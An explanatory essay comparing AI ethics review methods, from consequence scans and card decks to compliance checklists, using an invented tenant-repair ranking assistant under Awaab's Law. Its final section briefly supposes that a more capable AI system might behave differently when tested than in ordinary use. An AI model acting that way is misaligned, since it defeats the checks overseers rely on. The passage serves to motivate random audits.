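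One engineer said that the members of a team did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the review panel, so they spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use their technology. This was practically an anticipatory exercise, and the team held it because someone with a say over its funding would read the result. That influence also had a drawback, since in some early statements teams named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. In response, the organisers required every statement to include mitigations.

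A grant team, like a product team, is a small group working on its own project while the design is still open. But the researchers had no client waiting for automatic refusals, and they could change their main question without losing sales. Product teams also seldom have to satisfy outsiders before they get their budget. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could use a similar moment, such as when they allocate new staff. The housing company might release the second half of the tool's budget only after the team has answered questions from a panel that includes tenants.

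The arrangement has at least lasted. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of requiring the review for the institute's grants.

### The search for a changed product

There appears to be no published account of a consequence scan or an ethics card session that stopped a product. Some accounts describe smaller effects, such as the GOV.UK Forms team's tasks and the changes that developers reported after reading sticky stories, but none includes an independent check of a released product.

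*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) mentions that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, accepted several papers conditionally in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds. The conference's ethics reviewers could turn down a paper, but participants in an ethics card session usually cannot stop a product. A rejected paper may also describe a system that already exists, so rejecting it may not change what is built.

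The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that sessions have no effect. A company has little reason to announce that it almost launched something harmful, and many of the teams that Widder and colleagues approached were reluctant to give them access because the work was sensitive. Teams also won't write articles about changes as small as adding a telephone number to a letter. But companies such as Salesforce and Microsoft promote these methods, and a clear success would be good publicity. The lack of a published success after more than seven years of consequence scanning is some evidence against frequent, dramatic effects, but much weaker evidence against small ones.

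Even a convincing account of a change would leave some doubt about whether the exercise caused it. If the complaints team dropped automatic refusals a week after its session, the session might have persuaded the product owner, or a lawyer might have done so the day before the change.

### The criticism that toolkits ignore power

Some critics think these tools direct attention to the wrong part of the problem. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Wong, Madaio and Merrill examined how toolkits portray the work of AI ethics and the people who do it. They argue that a toolkit shapes its users' "professional vision", a profession's shared way of seeing and understanding events. Widder and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that toolkits tend to present ethics as narrow technical work, with little about wider social issues or the power relations around that work.

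For example, the complaints team might have a toolkit that explains how to compare refusal rates between tenants who write good English and those who don't. The toolkit would be useful, but it wouldn't help an engineer tell the manager that the company shouldn't have sold automatic refusals.

Os Keyes and colleagues made a similar point in a satirical paper that Widder and colleagues cite. It describes a system that turns elderly people into nutritious slurry but satisfies the usual principles of fairness, accountability and transparency. A team that examines only how well it builds a system can overlook what the system is for.

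One reply is that not every ethical problem should go to the development team. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues this, and places the question of whether to develop a particular tool in business ethics. This is fair to the developers, who didn't sign the contract with the client. But it is also the out-of-scope argument, and it works only if the people running the business ask whether the tool should be built. Nobody will have considered refusing the work if the directors assume that the team's ethics session covered it and the team assumes that the directors did.

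Defenders can also point to tools that go further, such as HEAT and the 2020 fairness checklist, which has an item about power. Michael Madaio worked on both the checklist and *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, so the critics and the toolmakers overlap. But the item about power is hard to turn into a task, which suggests that a tool can mention power without helping a team deal with it.

A deck of cards also can't change who writes the performance reviews, and it seems unreasonable to expect it to. Widder and colleagues suggest only that a session could start with participants discussing differences in rank, age and gender, and they admit that this would not remove the differences. The discussion might even make people quieter, since an engineer may not want to talk about a manager's power in front of that manager.

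Deciding beforehand who has to answer a concern that the team can't settle would probably help more. The housing company could name a director who replies in writing within two weeks to anything the team marks as out of scope. The director could still keep the refusals but would have to give a reason, and the engineer wouldn't have to start an argument with the manager to get one.

### A trial that companies could run

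Researchers have already run randomised trials of software work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one that randomised, task by task, whether developers could use AI tools. After the study, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. Those tools are now out of date, but the result still suggests that developers can also be wrong about whether an ethics session influenced their design.

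Berman and colleagues recommend starting with a theory of change, which sets out step by step how using a tool should lead to the desired result. Researchers can then measure each step:

| What has to happen | What the researchers could measure |
|---|---|
| Members notice more harms | A private list that each member writes after the session |
| They say what they noticed | The share of privately listed harms that appear in the team's log |
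| Someone accepts a mitigation | New backlog items that address a harm |
| The team builds it | Completed mitigations in the product six months later |
| People are better off | Complaints, appeals and calls to people the tool refused |

Suppose several companies provide 84 teams. Researchers randomly assign 42 to hold a one-hour consequence scan and the other 42 to discuss their product for an hour without the method. Both groups get the same time to think, so a difference between them should come from the structure of the exercise.

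The researchers could also test the effect of authority by randomly choosing 21 teams in each group and naming a director who must answer every concern in writing within two weeks. They could then use the same 84 teams to measure how the scan and the director's replies each change products, as long as neither effect depends much on the other.

Assigning whole teams makes sense because colleagues who share an office will talk about the session. The companies should also enter teams in the trial without asking for volunteers, who would mostly be people who already care. Teams that don't get the scan at first could have it after six months, so no manager has to give it up permanently.

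A first trial could detect a large effect, but many companies would have to pool their results to detect a modest one. Suppose 30% of teams would release at least one useful mitigation without the scan, and 60% would with it. A trial with 42 teams on each side would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the scan raised the figure only to 40%, the trial would need about 356 teams on each side for the same chance.

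Two assessors who don't know which session a team had could read all the team's completed tasks and compare the product before and after the session. Counting only the backlog items labelled "ethics" would be misleading, because a team that has just held a scan may use the label for work it had already planned. The researchers should publish their scoring rules before the trial begins and remove any mention of the session from the records the assessors read. *Echoes of AI* (2025), which reports a preregistered randomised trial with mostly professional developers, is a precedent for such planning.

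The assessors would also have to look for features that a team dropped, since these never appear in a release. They could ask users and other affected people to rate how much each change matters. If they only counted changes, ten small edits to the wording of letters would outweigh the removal of automatic refusals.

Companies might not want outsiders to read their backlogs. Their own staff could remove confidential details first, and an independent auditor could check a random sample against the originals. The private lists need stronger protection, because managers could use them to find out who has been critical. Berman and colleagues also warn that experiments usually assume a stable method, while software teams constantly change how they work. The researchers could keep the session's procedure fixed for six months and let the teams change everything else.

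The measures would also help a company decide what to do next. If the scan makes the private lists longer but not the team's log, people are noticing harms but not raising them, so a better card deck would not help much. If the log gets longer but the products stay the same, the company should probably spend less on workshops and have its directors give more time to answering what the teams have already said.

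## The frameworks compared on one product

These methods are easier to compare when one team uses them all on the same product. The product here is an invented AI assistant that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency for an English housing association, a type of landlord that lets social housing. Real products come close to it. *AI phone system handles tenant repairs for housing providers* (Loc, 2026) describes a British out-of-hours line on which an AI receptionist takes repair calls, gives safety advice and passes reports to on-call staff within seconds. *New AI tool could help councils flag risks in social housing* (Lepone, 2026) reports that authorities in Cambridge are developing a predictive tool for maintaining social housing.

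The invented association receives 85 requests each working day, mostly through an app. The assistant scores each request from 0 to 100, and two schedulers send plumbers and electricians to the highest-scoring requests first. The developers trained it on five years of old requests, using the number of days staff took to respond as the measure of urgency. The team has eight members: a product owner, two developers, a data scientist, a designer, the repairs manager, a scheduler and a call handler. The assistant only affects who waits and, unlike the complaints tool in earlier examples, does not refuse any requests.

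### Four methods, four different worries

In a consequence scan, the team would list what the ranking might cause, intended or not. One of mySociety's prompts is "If people use this service instead of others what could result?" The call handler might answer that when tenants type a request, staff can't ask them questions as they used to. For example, an older man might write that he is sorry to bother anyone but the boiler is a bit off. On the phone, she would have learned within a minute that he has had no heating for four days. The assistant would probably give his polite message a low score. The team would log the problem, somebody's name and perhaps a task, such as adding "How long has this been going on?" to the form.

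The same team could easily miss what happens at the bottom of the list over a month, because people tend to picture one request on one day. If 85 requests arrive each day and the workers can make 80 visits, 100 requests will be outstanding after 20 working days, whatever order staff take them in. If staff take the oldest first, a new request will then wait a little over a day. If they always take the highest score first, almost everybody gets a visit the same day, but the 100 lowest-scoring requests never get one. A developer could work this out in five minutes, but the scan doesn't call for the calculation.

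For the open card deck, the team could use Nokia's AI Design toolkit. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) includes its prompts. One card is about measurement errors in the input data and the assumptions behind it. After reading it, the data scientist might realise that the old records show how quickly staff came, not how urgent the problem was. Staff may have come quickly to tenants who rang every morning. The team could then ask surveyors to score a sample of old requests by danger. The toolkit saves the team's answers as a PDF, while with a paper deck the only record is whatever notes people take.

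The team would be less likely to discover a deadline in housing law this way. The deck has a card about handling data lawfully, but the team couldn't work out a repair deadline from it. One participant in Sadek and colleagues' workshops, who knew little about the law, complained that the cards gave no help "except highlighting my ignorance".

On the Moral-IT board, the group might write "the most vulnerable tenants wait longest" as its main risk. Urquhart and Craigon's deck includes cards called Fairness and Justice, Special Categories of Data (the legal term for sensitive information such as health records) and Limited Data Collection. Comparing these could reveal that collecting less data protects tenants' privacy but conflicts with fairness, because the assistant can move a household with a newborn up the list only if the association knows about the newborn. Shelter's *How Awaab's law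 changes the rules on hazards in social housing* explains that a hazard may become an emergency if somebody in the home is pregnant or very young, so the association can't solve this by collecting nothing. In the row for obstacles, the repairs manager might add that the records of who lives where are years out of date.

The completed board would preserve this reasoning, but it wouldn't name anyone to update the records. Since the group chooses one ethical risk at the start, it may never get to practical side effects such as extra travel, which no card in the deck covers. A plumber who follows a list sorted by urgency drives back and forth across town all day. If that cuts daily visits from 80 to 70, the backlog grows by 15 requests a day instead of five.

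A compliance checklist for this product would start from Awaab's Law, named after Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died in 2020 after prolonged exposure to mould in his home. The British government's *Awaab's Law in the social rented sector* sets out what social landlords in England must do. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of an emergency hazard, they must investigate it and make the home safe. For a possible significant hazard, they have ten working days to investigate and another five working days after the investigation to do the safety work. The rules on significant hazards at first covered only damp and mould, but since 30 November 2026 they have also covered others, including excess cold, fire and electrical hazards.

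Two items on the checklist might be "Does every possible emergency reach a person at once, whatever its score?" and "Can a low score delay a damp investigation beyond ten working days?" The second would expose the problem with low-scored cases, at least for damp. The record would be a set of dated answers with a name beside each.

However, the deadlines run only from the moment the landlord becomes aware of a hazard. Under the government's draft guidance, *Awaab's Law* (2025), a tenant who mentions mould to a visiting maintenance officer has made the landlord aware. But if a tenth of the tenants with damp gave up halfway through the app's form, their reports would never reach the association, so it would have fewer deadlines to meet and its compliance figures might even improve. The draft guidance says landlords should encourage reporting, but it uses "should" for good practice and "must"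 for legal requirements, so a checklist of legal requirements alone would leave this out.

### What the sessions cost

The GOV.UK Forms team's scan took an hour, and so did the card workshops that Elsayed-Ali and colleagues ran. Moral-IT sessions averaged two and a half hours, with an average of four people, so the association's team would split into two groups. Published accounts give no comparable time for a checklist like this one. As a guess, the product owner and a housing lawyer might need two hours each. In staff hours, the scan, the cards, the board and the checklist would then take:

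(8 × 1) + (8 × 1) + (8 × 2.5) + (2 × 2) = 8 + 8 + 20 + 4 = 40

That is about a week's work for one person. The estimate excludes preparation and follow-up, which Salesforce includes in its version of the scan. If everyone spent 15 minutes listing consequences beforehand and three people met for an hour afterwards to set priorities, the scan would take 13 staff hours instead of eight.

NCVO's *Consequence scanning when you work with technology*, guidance from a British membership body for charities, suggests only 15 minutes for a low-risk situation, or two staff hours across this team. This tool isn't low-risk, because it can leave someone in a cold flat.

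At the pace of Elsayed-Ali and colleagues' workshops, the team would discuss only eight of Nokia's 20 cards in an hour. If it drew the cards at random, it would have a 40% chance of discussing the one about measurement errors.

Acting on a concern will often take more time than finding it, so a plan that covers only the workshops may leave out most of the work. If two surveyors each scored 1,000 old requests at two minutes per request, they would spend about 67 hours in total, more than all four sessions together.

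The table compares the four methods as this association might use them.

| | Consequence scan | Open card deck | Moral-IT board | Compliance checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of use | First concept, roadmap and each new feature | Mainly design | Design, for a real or imagined technology | Design, then before each release |
| Time | About an hour | About an hour for eight cards | Two and a half hours | Perhaps two hours each for two people |
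| Who takes part | The team, plus colleagues who deal with users | The team | Groups of about four | The product owner and a lawyer |
| Source of the questions | Doteveryone | The deck's designers | Two academics | Law and company rules |
| Output | A log with names and tasks | Notes or a PDF | A completed board with reasons and obstacles | Dated answers |
| Who must respond | Whoever the log names | Nobody, unless the team chooses someone | Nobody, unless the team chooses someone | The association |
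| Typical failure | The team works on what is easy to fix | A good discussion leads to no task | Safeguards have no owner | People tick items without checking |
| Strength of evidence | Weak: accounts from users and promoters | Weak: small studies, mostly without a comparison group | Weak: five groups and no reported follow-up | Mixed in surgery, little for AI products |

Tenants are missing from the row on who takes part, as they usually are. *Card-based workshop*, an entry in a catalogue from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists project managers, architects and developers as the users of such workshops, and consumers only among the people affected.

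The checklist also differs from the other frameworks because it covers duties that a landlord is legally bound to meet. Awaab's Law becomes part of the tenancy agreement, so a tenant can sue a landlord that breaks it, whereas nobody can sue a team for ignoring the Fairness and Justice card.

### A direct comparison of two toolkits

Sadek and colleagues compared two toolkits directly, which few researchers have done. They narrowed 63 toolkits down to Nokia's AI Design toolkit and MIT's AI Blindspots cards. Nokia's prompts are short and general, while the MIT cards include examples, case studies and recommendations.

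The study involved 17 early-career AI researchers, 16 of them students, in four online workshops of two and a half hours each. Each person worked alone on an imaginary chatbot that helps people manage their health. They spent 30 minutes with each toolkit, listing what a team should do to make the chatbot responsible. Eight started with the Nokia cards and nine with the MIT cards.

People listed more ideas with the Nokia cards, whichever deck they used first. Those who started with the Nokia cards listed 84 ideas, then 35 with the MIT cards. Those who started with the MIT cards listed 42, then 69 with the Nokia cards. Overall, people averaged nine ideas each with the Nokia cards and four and a half with the MIT cards.

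This result doesn't clearly favor open prompts, because the participants had 20 Nokia cards and only seven MIT cards. They came up with 11 ideas per MIT card and fewer than eight per Nokia card. They had also spent at least half an hour of the same workshop matching the Nokia cards to a list of human values, so they already knew that deck well. Two of the four researchers worked at Nokia Bell Labs, although they did report complaints about their company's toolkit. Nobody brainstormed without cards, so the study can't show how many of the ideas were due to either deck.

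The result also seems to conflict with the Farsight study, in which concrete examples helped people list more harms and a written guide with general questions did not. The different numbers of cards and the head start could explain the conflict. Sadek and colleagues counted steps and considerations as well, while the Farsight researchers counted harms.

The participants' comments are more useful than the totals. Nine thought the MIT cards suited solo work and the Nokia cards suited teams, though they had brainstormed alone with both. All 17 appreciated the MIT examples and advice, but some found the recommendations too broad to act on, and one said a case study could limit people to one way of seeing the problem. Another noticed that the Nokia toolkit would accept anything typed into its boxes and still show progress, so a team could complete this "open" deck with as little thought as a checklist.

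### Who the tools are for

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, sorted 226 tools by the people they are meant for and the stages of an AI system's life they address. The nine stages start with "value proposition", where an organisation decides whether the system is worth having, and end with monitoring after launch.

The researchers also checked whether each tool came with evidence that its makers had tested its usability or effectiveness. They found some for 82 of the 226 tools (36%). They report 151 tools without any, although the remainder should be 144. Consequence scanning is among the tools without evidence. A hypothetical case study counted as evidence, so even a "validated" tool may never have changed a product.

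Of the 82 validated tools, 78% were for developers, but only 11% were for end-users and 10% for affected communities. Sixty percent addressed statistical modelling, while only 17% addressed the value proposition. A tool can belong to several groups, so these figures overlap.

In the repair example, the end-users are the schedulers, because they work with the scores, and the tenants are the affected community. Both might question whether the association needs a ranking tool at all, since the association falls five visits short each day and one more plumber might close that gap. Kuehnert and colleagues found no validated tool for helping end-users take part in that first decision. They found one for affected communities, Microsoft's Community Jury.

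The review may overstate the gap somewhat, because the researchers searched academic databases for phrases such as "AI governance" and excluded tools without a clearly stated role or stage. A tenants' association that has questioned landlords' plans for thirty years probably has its own methods, but it wouldn't have published them under those terms.

Only two validated tools covered all nine stages. One is the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework for auditors, and the other is the fairness checklist that Madaio and colleagues designed with practitioners. The housing association could use that checklist from start to finish, but it would need to add the deadlines in Awaab's Law.

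### Which should come first

One sensible plan is to start with an open exercise to find concerns, then use a checklist to make sure the product meets known duties. A participant in Sadek and colleagues' study similarly suggested brainstorming with the Nokia cards, learning from the MIT cards how to handle the issues, and then returning to the Nokia cards to develop the ideas.

The best argument for this order is that starting with a list can end the discussion too early. A team that began with Awaab's Law might never hear about the man with the broken boiler. Starting with the scan also lets the team add its own concerns to the list. For example, the list can require somebody to check before every release that the form includes a question about how long the problem has lasted. Otherwise, the team may remove that question six months later to shorten the form.

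But a legal duty can change what the team is designing. Awaab's Law sets deadlines, so the assistant should probably sort requests by time remaining as well as by danger. Possible emergencies should go straight to a person, not into a ranked list. If a team scans a pure ranking tool and learns this a week later, it has spent eight staff hours discussing a design it has to replace. The GOV.UK Forms team's *Consequence scanning* recommends the exercise for a well-defined idea, and this idea isn't well defined until somebody has read the law.

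The legal items also require judgement. According to *Awaab's Law Phase 2*, by the law firm Bevan Brittan, the Awaab's Law deadlines don't apply where a reasonable landlord could not make the home safe in time, for example because it needs large structural work. Other laws may still require the repair. A developer who answers yes or no beside "meets the deadline" could easily get this wrong.

On balance, someone should check the law before the open exercise, and the full checklist should come after it. The lawyer could give the product owner one page of fixed duties, and the product owner could correct the design before the scan. The team would then hold the scan, add its most serious concerns to the checklist and complete the list before launch. This takes perhaps an hour longer than the simple order. No published study appears to have compared the two orders, so the recommendation rests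 on argument and a few participants' comments.

### Behaviour the team never chose

All four methods depend on people who know or can imagine what the product will do, so they are poorly suited to finding behaviour that a model learns in training, which nobody designed and perhaps nobody knows about.

Suppose the association's surveyors used to blame damp on tenants' "lifestyle" and close the reports without a visit. The old records would show slow responses to those reports, and the assistant could learn to give similar reports low scores. The government's draft guidance says it is unacceptable for landlords to assume that a tenant's lifestyle causes damp, so a checklist might include a question about whether staff make this assumption. Everyone could truthfully answer no while the assistant still ranked requests as if they did.

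None of the Moral-IT card titles refers to behaviour learned in training. The Nokia deck comes closer, with cards on comparing results between groups and testing the system continuously. But a card can only remind the team to run a test. The data scientist could change one detail in each of 200 damp reports, such as the tenant's name, the spelling or a mention of a solicitor, and see whether the scores change. The team should also repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the underlying model, because an update can change the scores without adding anything to the backlog, so it wouldn't prompt a new scan.

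This test finds only the patterns that somebody thought to check for. If the assistant had learned to give low scores to requests sent at three in the morning, changing names would not reveal it. A more capable system might also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

The association could therefore visit a random sample of homes with low-scoring requests, without needing a theory about what had gone wrong. If one in twenty of those requests were dangerous, 20 visits would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one, and 60 visits about a 95% chance.
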